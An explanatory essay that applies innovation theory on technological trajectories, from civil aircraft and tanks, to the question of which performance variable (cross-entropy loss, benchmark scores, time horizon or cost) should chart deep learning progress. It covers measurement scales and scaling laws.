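# Choosing the performance variable that defines the deep learning trajectory

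## What innovation theory means by a technological trajectory

In the economics of innovation, a technological trajectory is the path along which a technology improves while its basic design principles stay the same. Propeller airliners followed one from the 1930s to the 1950s, when each new model was a variation on earlier ones and was usually heavier, faster or able to fly further. Computer chips have followed another for more than half a century. Economists developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s to explain why a technology tends to advance in a few steady directions when in theory it could advance in almost any.

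Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which developers fit very large networks of adjustable numbers to very large quantities of data. Chatbots, coding assistants and image generators run on it. Researchers, investors and governments plot its progress using different measures, including prediction error, test scores, the length of the tasks a system can finish, and the price of completing a task. The measure plotted is called the performance variable. Curves for different variables need not have the same shape, since one can continue smoothly while another jumps and a third flattens. Anyone who wants to know whether deep learning is speeding up or slowing down therefore has to choose a variable first, as economists have done when studying older technologies.

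### Paradigms and trajectories

The standard account comes from Giovanni Dosi's *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982), which borrowed the word "paradigm" from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn had used it for the framework within which the scientists of a given period choose their puzzles and judge the solutions. Dosi defines a technological paradigm as "an outlook, a set of procedures, a definition of the relevant problems", together with the specific knowledge needed to solve them. Castaldi, Fontana and Nuvolari (2009), in *‘Chariots of fire’*, quote a narrower definition from later in Dosi's article, in which a paradigm is a "model and a pattern of solution of selected technological problems", based on selected scientific principles and selected materials. Engineers who share a paradigm have therefore already ruled out most of what they could be working on.

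Dosi argued that each paradigm "defines its own concept of 'progress'" based on its specific technological and economic trade-offs. A trajectory is then "the direction of advance within a technological paradigm".

An aircraft designer with a given engine and wing faces a trade-off between carrying more fuel to fly further and carrying more passengers over a shorter distance. The best attainable combinations form a trade-off frontier, on which one characteristic improves only if another gets worse. Progress along a trajectory moves the frontier outward, so that later aircraft can carry the same number of passengers further. Pedota, Grilli and Piscitello, in *Technological paradigms and the power of convergence*, describe the theory in these terms, as the improvement of selected performance trade-offs between a technology's attributes. The frontier moves in a space with several dimensions.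 For an aeroplane, Cimoli and Dosi (1995), in *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development*, list wing load (the weight each unit of wing area supports), take-off weight, speed and distance, along with inputs and production costs.

A paradigm has its own concept of progress because the dimensions of performance that matter can change when the technology does. Dosi and Nelson (2009), in *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes*, illustrate this with the electronic valve, the glass tube that amplified and switched currents before the transistor. Progress in valves was judged by heat loss, vacuum quality, size, and reliability over time. With solid-state components, heat loss became less relevant and miniaturization far more relevant. An engineer who kept plotting heat loss into the transistor era would have accurately tracked a variable that mattered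 much less than before.

It is an empirical claim that trajectories exist at all. Customers want different things and pay different prices for their inputs, so if designers could freely recombine everything they knew, one would expect products to scatter across the whole space of possible characteristics. Dosi and Nelson report that they cluster in narrow bands instead, and that analysts have generally found such bands wherever they bothered to plot the data. The explanation they offer is that technological knowledge is cumulative: people search near what they already know how to do. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter had made a related point in 1977 with their "natural trajectories", directions such as the mechanization of production that recur across industries and countries almost regardless of relative prices. (Nelson later conceded, with Dosi, that there is nothing strictly natural about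 them.)

Dosi's definition is looser than it may look. Pedota and colleagues stress that a trajectory is a cluster of directions, so rival directions can coexist within one paradigm until the market rewards some of them. For example, airlines and air forces had different priorities when buying aircraft, and Dosi and Nelson describe two distinct trajectories, one civilian and one military. Along each, the trade-offs between horsepower, take-off weight, cruise speed, wing load and range improved steadily and proportionally.

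### What the maker builds and what the user gets

The characteristics discussed so far are of two kinds. Some, like speed, matter to a passenger, while others, like wing load, do not. *A theoretical approach to the construction of technological output indicators* (Saviotti and Metcalfe, 1984) used this difference in a scheme for measuring technological change, and most later attempts to plot trajectories from product data draw on it. The scheme separates technical characteristics, which describe how a product is built or works inside, from service characteristics, which describe what it does for its user. A car's engine type, suspension and weight are technical characteristics, and its speed, comfort and reliability are service characteristics.

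The mapping between a product's technical characteristics and its services is seldom one-to-one. A heavier car may ride more comfortably but accelerate more slowly, so a single technical change affects several services. Castaldi and colleagues conclude that anyone plotting a trajectory has to know whether a change in a product is a change in its technical characteristics, its services, or the mapping between them.

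The development of the tank from 1915 to 1945 shows how measuring a technology by a single variable can mislead. Most tanks of the First World War carried guns of 20 to 40 mm. The French Char 2C carried a 75 mm gun and the German K-Wagen had 77 mm guns, calibres that designers returned to only in the late 1930s. Judged by gun calibre alone, these two tanks were some twenty years ahead of their time, but they were so heavy that they were of little use. The French built ten and the Germans two. An army wants a tank to combine firepower, protection and mobility, and these designs gave up mobility for firepower.

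The line between technical and service characteristics is not always clear, even for simple machines. Castaldi and colleagues classify a tank's road speed as a technical characteristic because the service is mobility, which on soft ground also depends on weight. In the aircraft study below, speed is a service characteristic. Both choices are sensible, but they rest on slightly different tests. In the tank study, the test is whether a quantity describes the inside of the artefact. In the aircraft study, it is whether producers can directly manipulate the quantity or buyers weigh it when they purchase. The two tests usually agree, but they sometimes give different answers for deep learning.

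### Civil aircraft, 1913 to 1997

*Scaling Trajectories in Civil Aircraft (1913-1997)* (Frenken and Leydesdorff, 2000) describes each of 143 passenger aircraft by six numbers. Here are those numbers for the Douglas DC3, the twin-engined American airliner of 1936 that historians commonly treat as the dominant design of the propeller age.

| Characteristic | Kind | DC3 |
|---|---|---|
| Engine power | technical | 1,636 kW |
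| Wing span | technical | 28.96 m |
| Fuselage length | technical | 19.63 m |
| Take-off weight | service | 12,701 kg |
| Speed | service | 274 km/h |
| Range | service | 1,650 km |

They did not choose among the six. They divided each number by each of the others, which gives thirty ratios per aircraft (engine power to wing span, range to speed, and so on), and treated the ratios as a picture of the design's trade-offs. Dividing each ratio by the sum of all thirty turns the picture into a set of shares that add up to one. To compare an earlier design with shares *p* and a later one with shares *q*, they computed

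I(q|p) = Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / pᵢ),

a standard measure from information theory of how much one distribution departs from another, in bits. Suppose somebody built an aircraft with exactly twice the DC3's value on all six characteristics. Every ratio would stay the same and I would be zero: a perfectly scaled DC3. The larger I gets, the more the proportions have changed. So the measure tracks whether designers are still building the same kind of aircraft. It does not track how good the aircraft is, since the imaginary double-sized DC3 would fly twice as fast and twice as far and still score zero. ("Scaling" here means keeping the proportions while changing the size. In deep learning the word usually means spending more on training.)

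The results fit the theory fairly well. When I is averaged between each aircraft and all the designs of the following five years, two cycles appear, each starting with a period of experiment and ending with the industry copying a common set of proportions. In the first cycle the most copied designs were four-engined propeller aircraft, the Douglas DC4 (0.024 bits) and the Boeing 377 (0.028). In the second they were twin-engined jets of the 1980s such as the Airbus A320 (0.034). The famous designs came earlier in both cases. The Boeing 707 opened the successful jet line in 1957, and the industry took about thirty years to converge. The same method applied to 180 helicopters showed slow convergence but no such cycles, which is some reassurance that the method does not produce cycles that aren't in the data.

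They also had a test for breaks in a trajectory. The measure I is not an ordinary distance, so the steps from design A to B and from B to C can add up to less than the step from A to C, giving a negative difference. When that happens, B has redirected the line. In the Douglas series from the DC3 to the MD85, it happened only at the DC8, where the company switched from propellers to turbofan jets with swept wings and a change of paradigm should therefore appear. The test also weakly flags the Boeing 767 as a break between the 757 and the 777. Nobody would call that a new paradigm, so I wouldn't put much weight on a single small negative difference.

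If only one variable had been used, the measured rate of progress would have depended on which one. From the DC3 in 1936 to the DC7 in 1956, the speed of propeller airliners doubled, while their take-off weight and range rose by a factor of five, which means doubling in under nine years. Charts of speed and range would both have been accurate, but a forecaster extrapolating them in 1956 would have reached different conclusions about the coming decade. Speed was also the variable on which the paradigm was nearing its limit, since propellers lose effectiveness quickly as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound. A chart of range or weight might not have shown that limit.

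Which designs count as outliers also depends on the variable chosen. The French Caravelle, a jet of 1955, could fly at over 775 km/h, nearly three times the speed of the DC3 of nineteen years earlier, but its range of 1,740 km was only about 5 percent longer. Frenken and Leydesdorff give the poor range as part of the reason it failed in the market. Concorde is a stronger case. On a chart of top speed, civil aviation improves until Concorde and has declined since. In the study, supersonic airliners are among the failures, designs that departed from existing practice and that hardly anyone followed.

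Even within the Douglas line, no single variable could have defined the trajectory, because the design principles stayed the same while the direction of improvement changed from model to model. The DC4 was a larger DC3 and the DC5 a smaller one. The DC6 was faster than the DC4 because its pressurised cabin let it fly higher, and the DC7 stood out for its range.

Using all thirty ratios avoids having to settle which characteristics are technical and which are services, according to the paper, but it still requires choosing which variables to include. The paper attributes the DC3's victory over the Boeing 247 partly to its 21 to 28 seats, against 10 to 12, yet the six variables do not include seats, fuel consumption or ticket price. The units also matter. With weight in kilograms, the ratio of take-off weight to fuselage length makes up 44 percent of the DC3's total. With weight in tonnes,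 that share drops to about a tenth of one percent, and other ratios dominate. A perfectly scaled aircraft scores zero either way, but every score above zero depends partly on an arbitrary choice of units.

### How developers make and run a deep learning system

A deep learning model is a long chain of arithmetic containing adjustable numbers, called parameters. Large models have hundreds of billions of them or more. Training sets the parameters. A program runs the model on examples, measures the error, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it, and repeats this an enormous number of times. For a language model, the examples are text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the task is to predict the next token. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used in training, and it grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of data.

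After the first and broadest round of training, developers put the model through further rounds, called post-training, to teach it to follow instructions, use tools such as a web browser, or solve problems whose answers a program can check. Inference is running the finished model, and inference compute is the arithmetic used to produce an answer. Users and developers can increase it by letting the model write out a long chain of reasoning first, or by running several attempts and keeping the best one. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models.

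### Where the candidate variables belong

Cross-entropy loss, the error that training reduces in a language model's predictions of the next token, is closest to the technical characteristics. Developers watch it constantly, but users never see it. Aircraft engineers care a great deal about a similar quantity, the ratio of lift to drag, which passengers don't consider when they buy tickets.

Loss can be called no more than "nearest", because it fails the stricter of the two tests. Developers cannot set it directly. They set the size of the model, the amount of data and the training compute, and the loss results from those choices. One could reasonably say that those three are the technical characteristics and that loss is their first product, an intermediate step towards a service. Prediction is more or less the service in a phone keyboard that suggests the next word, but it is only a distant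 contributor to the service in a system that people use to repair software.

Benchmark scores are proxies for services. They pass the purchasing test because buyers consult them, but a score is useful only to the extent that it correlates with something the buyer wants. Developers can also train towards a benchmark, or towards very similar tasks, and to the extent that they do, the score behaves like a quantity that the producer manipulates. An aircraft's range doesn't have this problem, because an aircraft can do well on a range test only by flying far.

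Time horizon is the length of the tasks that a system completes with a stated probability, measured by how long they take a human. It is also a stand-in for services, and perhaps a closer one, because many users pay to get work done. It loosely resembles an aircraft's range, in that it expresses how far the product goes before it fails. But an aircraft with fuel for 1,650 km cannot fly 5,000 km, whereas an AI system may finish some tasks far beyond its horizon and fail at some well inside it. The unit, human working time, also describes people and tasks rather than the system, which may take minutes over a task that takes a person a day.

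Cost is what the user gives up to get the service, so it is neither a technical variable nor a service variable. The aircraft study leaves it out, but it belongs in the space. Dosi's trade-offs were economic as well as technological, and Dosi and Nelson describe the trajectory of microelectronics as a relationship between chip density, speed and cost per bit of information. Cost is awkward to handle in deep learning because it is partly a setting. More inference compute often gets a better answer from the same model, so a benchmark score without a cost is incomplete, a bit like an aircraft's range without its payload.

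Post-training and inference compute also complicate the mapping from technical characteristics to services. A network with a given pretraining loss can deliver very different services depending on how it is post-trained, or on whether it gives a short answer or writes out an hour of reasoning. In Saviotti and Metcalfe's terms, the mapping changes while the technical characteristic stays the same. Pretraining loss therefore cannot measure this kind of progress. A benchmark score can, but it combines the change in the mapping with everything else that affects the score.

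According to Dosi, a paradigm determines which variables are relevant, so people working within it should not have to argue about what counts as progress. Deep learning looks like a paradigm in most other respects, since its practitioners share methods and a sense of which problems are worth attacking, yet they use at least four different variables to measure progress.

I think having several performance variables is not a puzzle in itself, since the theory expects several dimensions and aircraft designers cared about both speed and range without any crisis. But speed and range are physical quantities that meant the same thing in 1913 and in 1997, which is why two researchers could put 143 aircraft into one table. Nobody could yet build such a table for deep learning without first settling which text to compute the loss on, which benchmarks to include and whose working time to count. It may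 also be that the paradigm is young and its variables have yet to settle; jet airliners took some thirty years to converge on common proportions. Or perhaps different groups need different variables, with loss for those who train models and cost per task for those who pay for them, much as airlines and air forces followed separate trajectories with related machines. These explanations are compatible, but they differ in what they imply about a disagreement between two curves. If the variables are dimensions of a single frontier, the disagreement is information about how the frontier is moving, but if they have yet to settle, it may only reflect how somebody built the scale.

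## How the unit of measurement decides the shape of a curve

Two charts of deep learning progress can show differently shaped curves because they track aspects of the technology that improved at different rates, or only because their vertical axes use different scales.

### Three judgments about a curve

Progress is smooth over a period if each new value is roughly what a forecaster would have expected from the earlier ones, with no jump that stands out from the usual scatter around the trend. An ability is emergent if scores on it stay near zero for smaller systems and then rise to a high level over a short range of scale (model size or training compute). Someone who had seen only the smaller systems could not have predicted the rise by extrapolation. Progress is slowing if each additional year or unit of compute brings a smaller gain than the one before.

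We judge smoothness by how far a new value lies from the trend, emergence by how far a score lies from zero, and slowing by how one gain compares with the next. All three judgments depend on distances along the vertical axis. If those distances mean nothing, the chart cannot support any of the judgments, even when every number on it is correct.

### Three systems and four curves

Suppose a developer releases three AI systems a year apart. Each works through tasks with many steps and gets any given step right with probability *p*. This probability is 0.90 for the first system, 0.99 for the second and 0.999 for the third, so the error rate falls by a factor of ten each year. A single wrong step ruins the task, so a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. Here are four ways to plot these systems.

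| Performance variable | *p* = 0.90 | *p* = 0.99 | *p* = 0.999 | Apparent shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per step, −ln *p* (lower is better) | 0.105 | 0.010 | 0.001 | ever smaller improvements |
| Accuracy on 10-step tasks | 35% | 90% | 99% | slowing |
| Accuracy on 100-step tasks | about 0% | 37% | 90% | emergence |
| Task length completed half the time | 7 steps | 69 steps | 693 steps | exponential growth |

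On the 10-step test the gains are 56 points and then 9, which looks like a technology running out of room. On the 100-step test the first system succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts and the last one nine times in ten. The bottom row comes from solving *p*ⁿ = ½ for *n*, which gives

*n* = ln 2 / (−ln *p*),

or 0.693 divided by the loss per step. So the top and bottom rows contain the same information. On an ordinary axis, one flattens out towards zero and the other shoots upward. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, both are almost perfectly straight lines.

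Whether progress is smooth also depends on the row. Suppose the series included an older system, released a year before the first, with *p* = 0.35 and a loss of 1.05 per step. Its loss would fit the tenfold yearly decline exactly. On the 100-step test, however, the first three scores would be 0, 0 and 37 percent, and a forecaster who had seen only the first two would have expected another zero.

If the error rate falls tenfold once more, raising *p* to 0.9999, accuracy on 100-step tasks rises from 90 to 99 percent. Progress on this test now seems to be slowing, although earlier results seemed to show an ability emerging. On a new test with 1,000-step tasks, the last four systems would score about 0, 0, 37 and 90 percent, and an ability would again seem to emerge.

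The horizontal axis matters as well. Say the developer trained each of the three systems with ten times the compute of its predecessor, and count the first system's compute as one unit. The half-success length grows tenfold per year, but per unit of compute it grows at a constant rate: 62 more steps for 9 more units, then 624 more steps for 90 more units, or about 7 steps per unit both times. One person could call this exponential and another could call it linear, and both would be right. (The tenfold figure is invented for the sake of the arithmetic.)

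The formula *p*ⁿ assumes that the result of one step does not change the odds on the next, that all steps are equally hard, and that the system never repairs its own mistakes. A coding assistant that runs tests and fixes what fails breaks the last assumption. Unequal difficulty alone can also make a large difference. If a system gets each step right with probability 0.999 on half of its tasks and 0.80 on the other half, its average per step is still about 0.90, but it completes about 45 percent of 100-step tasks, where the formula predicts almost none. The *p*ⁿ example therefore shows that one improvement can produce all four shapes, but not which shape a real test will produce.

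### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Raising each 10-step accuracy to the tenth power gives the 100-step accuracy, so 0.904 becomes 0.37. This is a monotone transformation, meaning that a larger input always gives a larger output. Such a transformation keeps the systems in the same order but can change all the distances between them. Every row of the table is a monotone transformation of every other, once the loss is reversed so that higher is better.

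How far a scale can be transformed without losing information depends on its type. The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the usual classification in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). An ordinal scale, such as the one geologists use to rank minerals by hardness, carries only order, so any monotone transformation preserves its information. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal differences in the number stand for equal differences in the thing measured. An increase from 20 to 30 degrees is half as large as one from 100 to 120, and this remains true in Fahrenheit because converting only multiplies every value by a constant and adds another. A ratio scale, such as length or Kelvin temperature, also has a true zero, so "twice as much" is meaningful. Celsius lacks a true zero, so two degrees is not twice as hot as one.

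*Measurement and Measurement Theory*, an encyclopedia article, gives the general rule that a statement is of little scientific use if its truth depends on the choice of scale. Test scores are hard to fit to this rule because their scale type is uncertain. The version of Stevens's table in *S. S. Stevens Revisited* lists raw scores as ordinal and standard scores (scores restated as distances from the average) as interval, with a question mark.

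A test score of 20 percent means exactly twice as many questions answered correctly as a score of 10 percent, but it may show only that mathematical skill is higher, not by how much. If so, anyone can redraw a rising series of scores so that its gains are equal, shrinking or growing.

The claim that progress is slowing requires at least an interval scale. The claim that capability doubles every year requires a ratio scale. The weaker claim that yearly gains grow by a constant factor requires only an interval scale, because adding a constant to every value doesn't change the gains. A claim of emergence requires that a score of zero mean the ability is absent, which isn't true on most tests. For example, the first system in the table scores practically zero on 100-step tasks even though it gets 90 percent of the individual steps right.

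### Lewis's argument

In *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gregory Lewis (2026) applied this reasoning to every common measure of AI progress. His argument is roughly as follows.

1. Claims that AI is improving exponentially, hitting a wall or making a big leap compare amounts, so they need at least an interval scale.
2. A score supports such a claim about capability only if two links are very tight: the link from the score to the thing tested, and the link from the thing tested to the capability people care about.
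3. For every existing measure at least one of those links is loose.
4. The measures give curves of different shapes, and little outside the measures can settle which shape is right.

The conclusion is that present measures can rank AI systems but cannot establish the shape of growth in AI capability.

The first premise relies on Stevens's classification, which has critics. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that people who use his terms have never dealt with the classical objections to them. Lewis partly agrees with such critics. Researchers get sensible answers from averages and regressions on IQ scores, even though IQ may be only ordinal, because those methods tolerate a fair amount of warping of the scale. Judgments about the shape of a curve tolerate much less, so the first premise seems safe.

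Lewis supports the second premise with cases from sport. Someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, because time over a short distance is very nearly what people mean by speed. In football, a stopwatch can measure a player's running speed on a ratio scale, and faster players are on the whole better, but nobody thinks that footballing ability is proportional to running speed. A loose positive correlation between two quantities is enough to infer order in one from order in the other, but not the size of the differences.

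The third premise needs a separate argument for each measure. Benchmark scores have floors and ceilings, and the value of a percentage point varies between uses. Lewis suggests that the last fraction of a percent may be all that matters for an autopilot, while any success rate above zero could be transformative for scientific breakthroughs. Elo ratings, which chess organisations calculate from wins and losses, are a better measure. The strengths behind them have a true zero, and doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against anyone. This works because being good at chess is almost the same as winning at chess. The same method gives an odd result for homework. A pupil who gets six answers out of ten right has odds of 3 to 2, and one who gets four right has odds of 2 to 3. The ratio between these odds is 9 to 4, but no teacher would call the first pupil 2.25 times as good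 at mathematics.

The formula that converts scores into abilities sets the intervals on a capability index. It usually comes from item response theory, a branch of educational testing. Lewis compares prediction error to human reaction time, which is measured in a physical unit and has a real but weak connection with intelligence.

Time horizon has both a natural unit and a true zero, so Lewis criticises it on different grounds. In the figures Lewis uses, METR, the research organisation that publishes the best-known horizons, put Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and its successor Opus 4.6 at 719. If capability were proportional to horizon, this single update would have added more than the whole history of computing up to Opus 4.5. Lewis admits that the comparison may be unfair, since Opus 4.6 was somewhat above trend and estimates of horizons that long are very uncertain. But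 any exponential adds more in slightly over one doubling time than in all the time before it. In the worked example, the last system adds 624 steps to the previous 69.

This is the least convincing step in the argument. Any quantity that doubles regularly behaves this way. The number of transistors on a chip did so for decades, and nobody concluded that transistors were the wrong thing to count. Lewis has only an intuition that capability did not grow like that. Many people share it, but those who think work done per task is what matters could accept the consequence.

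The fourth premise is stronger. Lewis begins with two well-known charts. One shows METR's time horizon, which curves upward, and the other shows the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from the research organisation Epoch AI, which rises in nearly a straight line. Lewis regards them as essentially the same chart with a transformed vertical axis, much like plots of the half-success length in the table and its logarithm. A commenter on LessWrong, where Lewis also posted the essay, objected that the horizon should be plotted on a logarithmic axis, which makes straight lines obvious. Lewis replied that this settles how to display the data but not whether capability is proportional to the horizon or to its logarithm.

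### External units

Lizka Vaintrob made much the same complaint six months earlier in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (2026), but made an exception for scores in natural units, such as METR's time horizons, the speed-up people get from working with AI, and the profits of an AI agent. Lewis, too, thinks economic measures are the least bad, because people already state economic value in money.

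The worked example supports this reply but also shows its limits. A customer who pays a fixed fee for each completed 100-step task has a true ratio scale. In 100 attempts, the three systems complete about 0, 37 and 90 of these tasks, so for this customer progress has sped up. Another customer, who buys 10-step tasks on the same terms, gets about 35, 90 and 99, so for them progress has slowed down. Both are right, because an external unit fixes the scale for a particular use, much as airlines and air forces could each judge aircraft by their own needs. It does not provide a scale for capability in general.

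A natural unit doesn't make a trend safe to extrapolate. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum praised revenue as a measure, but noted that if Anthropic's revenue trend continued, the company would earn as much as the rest of the world economy in about three years.

Jeff Caruso, the founder of Q16, a company preparing a quarterly assessment of AI, proposed doing without a capability scale. Q16's panel will answer concrete questions about what changed in a quarter, and the headline number will be the panel's collective probability judgment about how near AI is to a defined threshold. Probabilities already have a scale, but somebody still has to define the threshold, and Caruso concedes that the old problem returns there.

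### Scales that people choose because they predict

Temperature is Lewis's favourite example of a good scale, but another reader on the same forum pointed out that it is less natural than it looks. Thermometers based on the expansion of a gas and thermometers based on electrical conductivity give two apparently linear scales, which agree only at the points where their makers calibrate them to match. Even the Kelvin scale is a choice, since one could argue that going from 10 to 100 kelvin is the same step as going from 100 to 1,000. Engineers, this reader said, list the outcomes they need and the quantities they can measure, build a model that connects the two, and keep checking whether it still works. On this view, people can judge a scale by how well it predicts, without asking whether it is the true one.

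AI measures have some predictive value. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a model's single index number closely matches its scores on the 39 underlying benchmarks. One LessWrong commenter cited a correlation of 0.85 between the index and METR's time horizon and called it partial validation, comparing it to the way people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Lewis agreed that this supports a general sense of "more capable", but not the claim that a given number of index points corresponds to a given gain in performance.

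That answer seems right, because several scales can predict equally well. Anyone who knows that the error rate in the worked example falls tenfold each year can forecast next year's value in every row of the table. The forecast relies on the regularity in the error rate, which is no reason to treat any one row as the measure of progress. Lewis adds that two quite different formulas for turning benchmark scores into an index have fitted the data about equally well. A good scale is useful in practice because a simple rule, such as "extend the straight line", works on it. A commenter on Vaintrob's post asked whether such lines stay straight if someone transformed the axis to make them straight, and we can find out only from later data.

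Thermometry also gives some reason for hope. Mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed slightly, and physicists worked back and forth between instruments and theory until they had a scale that depended on neither liquid. *Representational Measurement Theory*, a handbook chapter on half a century of work in psychology, rejects the conclusion that sound psychological measurement is impossible. Lewis accepts that AI measurement might develop similarly, possibly starting from the regular relation between prediction error and compute. This would be harder than it was for temperature, because AI measures produce curves with different overall shapes, not just small distortions, and because AI has few fixed points comparable to freezing and boiling.

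### What order alone can support

Lewis observes that most people can rank some gaps as well as levels. The difference in democracy between the United States and North Korea, for example, is plainly larger than the one between Iceland and the United States. Similarly, a finding that progress is slowing can survive some changes of scale. On the 10-step test, the first gain is 6.5 times the second, so a transformation reverses the slowdown only if it stretches the top of the scale, on average, more than 6.5 times as much as the middle. That would be an enormous distortion for a thermometer, but it is ordinary for AI, since moving from 10-step accuracy to half-success length stretches the top about 65 times as much.

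Some useful claims don't depend on the vertical distances between points on the curve. "Progress has stopped" is a safer claim than "progress is slowing", because if a new system does no better than the old one, the line does not rise on any scale that keeps the systems in the same order. Vaintrob notes that milestones don't depend on these distances either, because whether a system can yet do a given thing is a yes-or-no question. The same is true of the delay between one developer reaching a level and a rival matching it, which is measured in months along the horizontal axis.

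One reader on LessWrong thought that, for most purposes, the exact shape of the curve does not matter much if every available measure is rising. Another replied that grammar and vocabulary had improved but, in that reader's opinion, the writing had not. The second reader's objection is that the measures may not capture the right thing, and changing the scale would not fix that.

The choice of measure can also decide which of two systems ranks higher. Vaintrob describes two systems on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems in tiers. One solves about 40 percent of the easier tiers and 20 percent of the hardest, while the other solves about 60 percent and 5 percent, which was roughly how two of Google's Gemini 3 models compared at the time. Which is better at mathematics depends on how much weight the hardest problems get, so a single axis cannot rank them until someone chooses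 that weight.

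## Cross-entropy loss

A score on a set of mathematics problems depends on how much weight the hardest ones get. Cross-entropy loss counts every token in a text equally, but it still depends on the choice of text.

### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

When a language model predicts the next token, it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss uses only the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of *T* tokens,

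*L* = −(1/*T*) Σ ln *p*(*xₜ* | *x*₁, …, *xₜ*₋₁),

where *p* is the probability of the token at position *t*, given everything before it. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.61. Confident mistakes are therefore expensive.

Suppose a model has processed the words "The cat" and the text goes on "sat on the mat". The model assigns probabilities of 0.10 to "sat", 0.50 to "on", 0.80 to "the" and 0.25 to "mat". The negative natural logarithms are 2.30, 0.69, 0.22 and 1.39. They add up to 4.61, so the loss is 1.15 per token. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here 3.16, so the uncertainty is about the same as in a choice among three equally likely tokens.

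Both numbers depend on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Another tokenizer might cut "mat" in two. If a model using it gives the whole phrase the same probability as before (0.01), the loss falls to 0.92 and the perplexity to 2.51, although the prediction is no better. Bits per byte removes this effect by measuring the total loss in bits, using base-2 logarithms, and dividing it by the length of the text in bytes. The phrase has 15 bytes, one for each letter and space, and a total loss of 6.64 bits, so it scores 0.44 bits per byte with either tokenizer.

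A program could compress the phrase to roughly 6.64 bits by using the model's probabilities to give likely tokens short codes. Some researchers therefore describe a language model as a compressor.

No model can bring the loss on ordinary text down to zero, because a sentence can usually continue in several ways. The lowest possible loss is the entropy of the text. For a sequence of fair coin tosses, this minimum is 0.69 per toss, but nobody knows what it is for English or computer code.

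### The power laws

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu trained models for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on larger and larger datasets. In each field the error followed a power law, meaning that every doubling of the data multiplied the error by about the same fraction. This gives a straight line on logarithmic axes. Better model designs moved the line down but did not seem to make it steeper. That fits Dosi's idea of a trajectory rather well, since the direction of advance stayed the same while the designs changed.

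In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found power laws linking a language model's loss to its number of parameters, training data and training compute. The exponent for compute was about 0.05, so a hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 100^−0.05, or 0.79. Under these formulas, the loss approaches zero as scale increases, but Kaplan and colleagues recognised that it would have to level off above zero because language has some entropy.

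Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind added the floor in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The term *A*/*N*^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and *B*/*D*^β is the extra loss from its limited data. The constants *A* and *B* set the scale of these terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as *N* and *D* grow. Enlarging the model without adding data reduces only the first term.

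Training compute is roughly 6*ND*, so for a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must be trained on less data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow in about equal proportion as compute increases, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had favoured using most of any increase for a larger model. To test the conclusion, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and used about the same compute.

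The advice held up better than the published constants. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), recovered the data points from a figure in the paper and found that the formula fitted them poorly. The reported error margins were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs, when DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. Their own fit gave

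*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658.

### A hundredfold increase in compute

The table applies the corrected formula to four models. Each model after the first has ten times the parameters and data of the one above it, and so a hundred times the compute. The third matches Chinchilla in parameters and data.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Total loss | Loss above the floor | Perplexity |
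|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 14 billion | 2.627 | 0.810 | 13.8 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 2.173 | 0.356 | 8.8 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | 0.157 | 7.2 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 | 0.069 | 6.6 |

Total loss falls by 17 percent in the first step, then by 9 and by 4. Perplexity falls by 36, 18 and 8 percent. On either measure progress is clearly slowing. But the loss above the floor falls by 56 percent every time, so on that measure each hundredfold increase does exactly as much as the last. (The largest models in DeepMind's fit had about 16 billion parameters, so the last two rows are extrapolations.)

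One reason to prefer the third measure is that it has a true zero, but nobody can observe that zero. DeepMind's original constants put the floor at 1.69 instead of 1.82. For a model like Chinchilla, the two versions give nearly the same total loss, 1.94 and 1.97 respectively. But the distance left to the floor is 0.25 with the original constants and 0.16 with the others, so the original estimate of the model's room for improvement is more than 50% larger.

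### The case for loss

Loss is a good candidate for the trajectory variable because pretraining reduces it. When engineers compare two model designs at this stage, they largely want to know which reaches a lower loss for the same compute. In Dosi's terms, lower loss for the same compute is close to the paradigm's own concept of progress.

Cross-entropy loss is also continuous, so it reflects any change in the probabilities a model assigns to the test text. Benchmark answers are usually scored as right or wrong, so a model may improve a good deal before its score changes. A test text can contain millions of tokens, which keeps random noise in the loss small. Loss also has no ceiling like that of a benchmark, which becomes useless once models answer nearly every question correctly.

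The greatest practical advantage of cross-entropy loss is that developers can predict it for large training runs from small ones. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss on internal company code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Such forecasts are useful to a developer about to spend a great deal on one training run.

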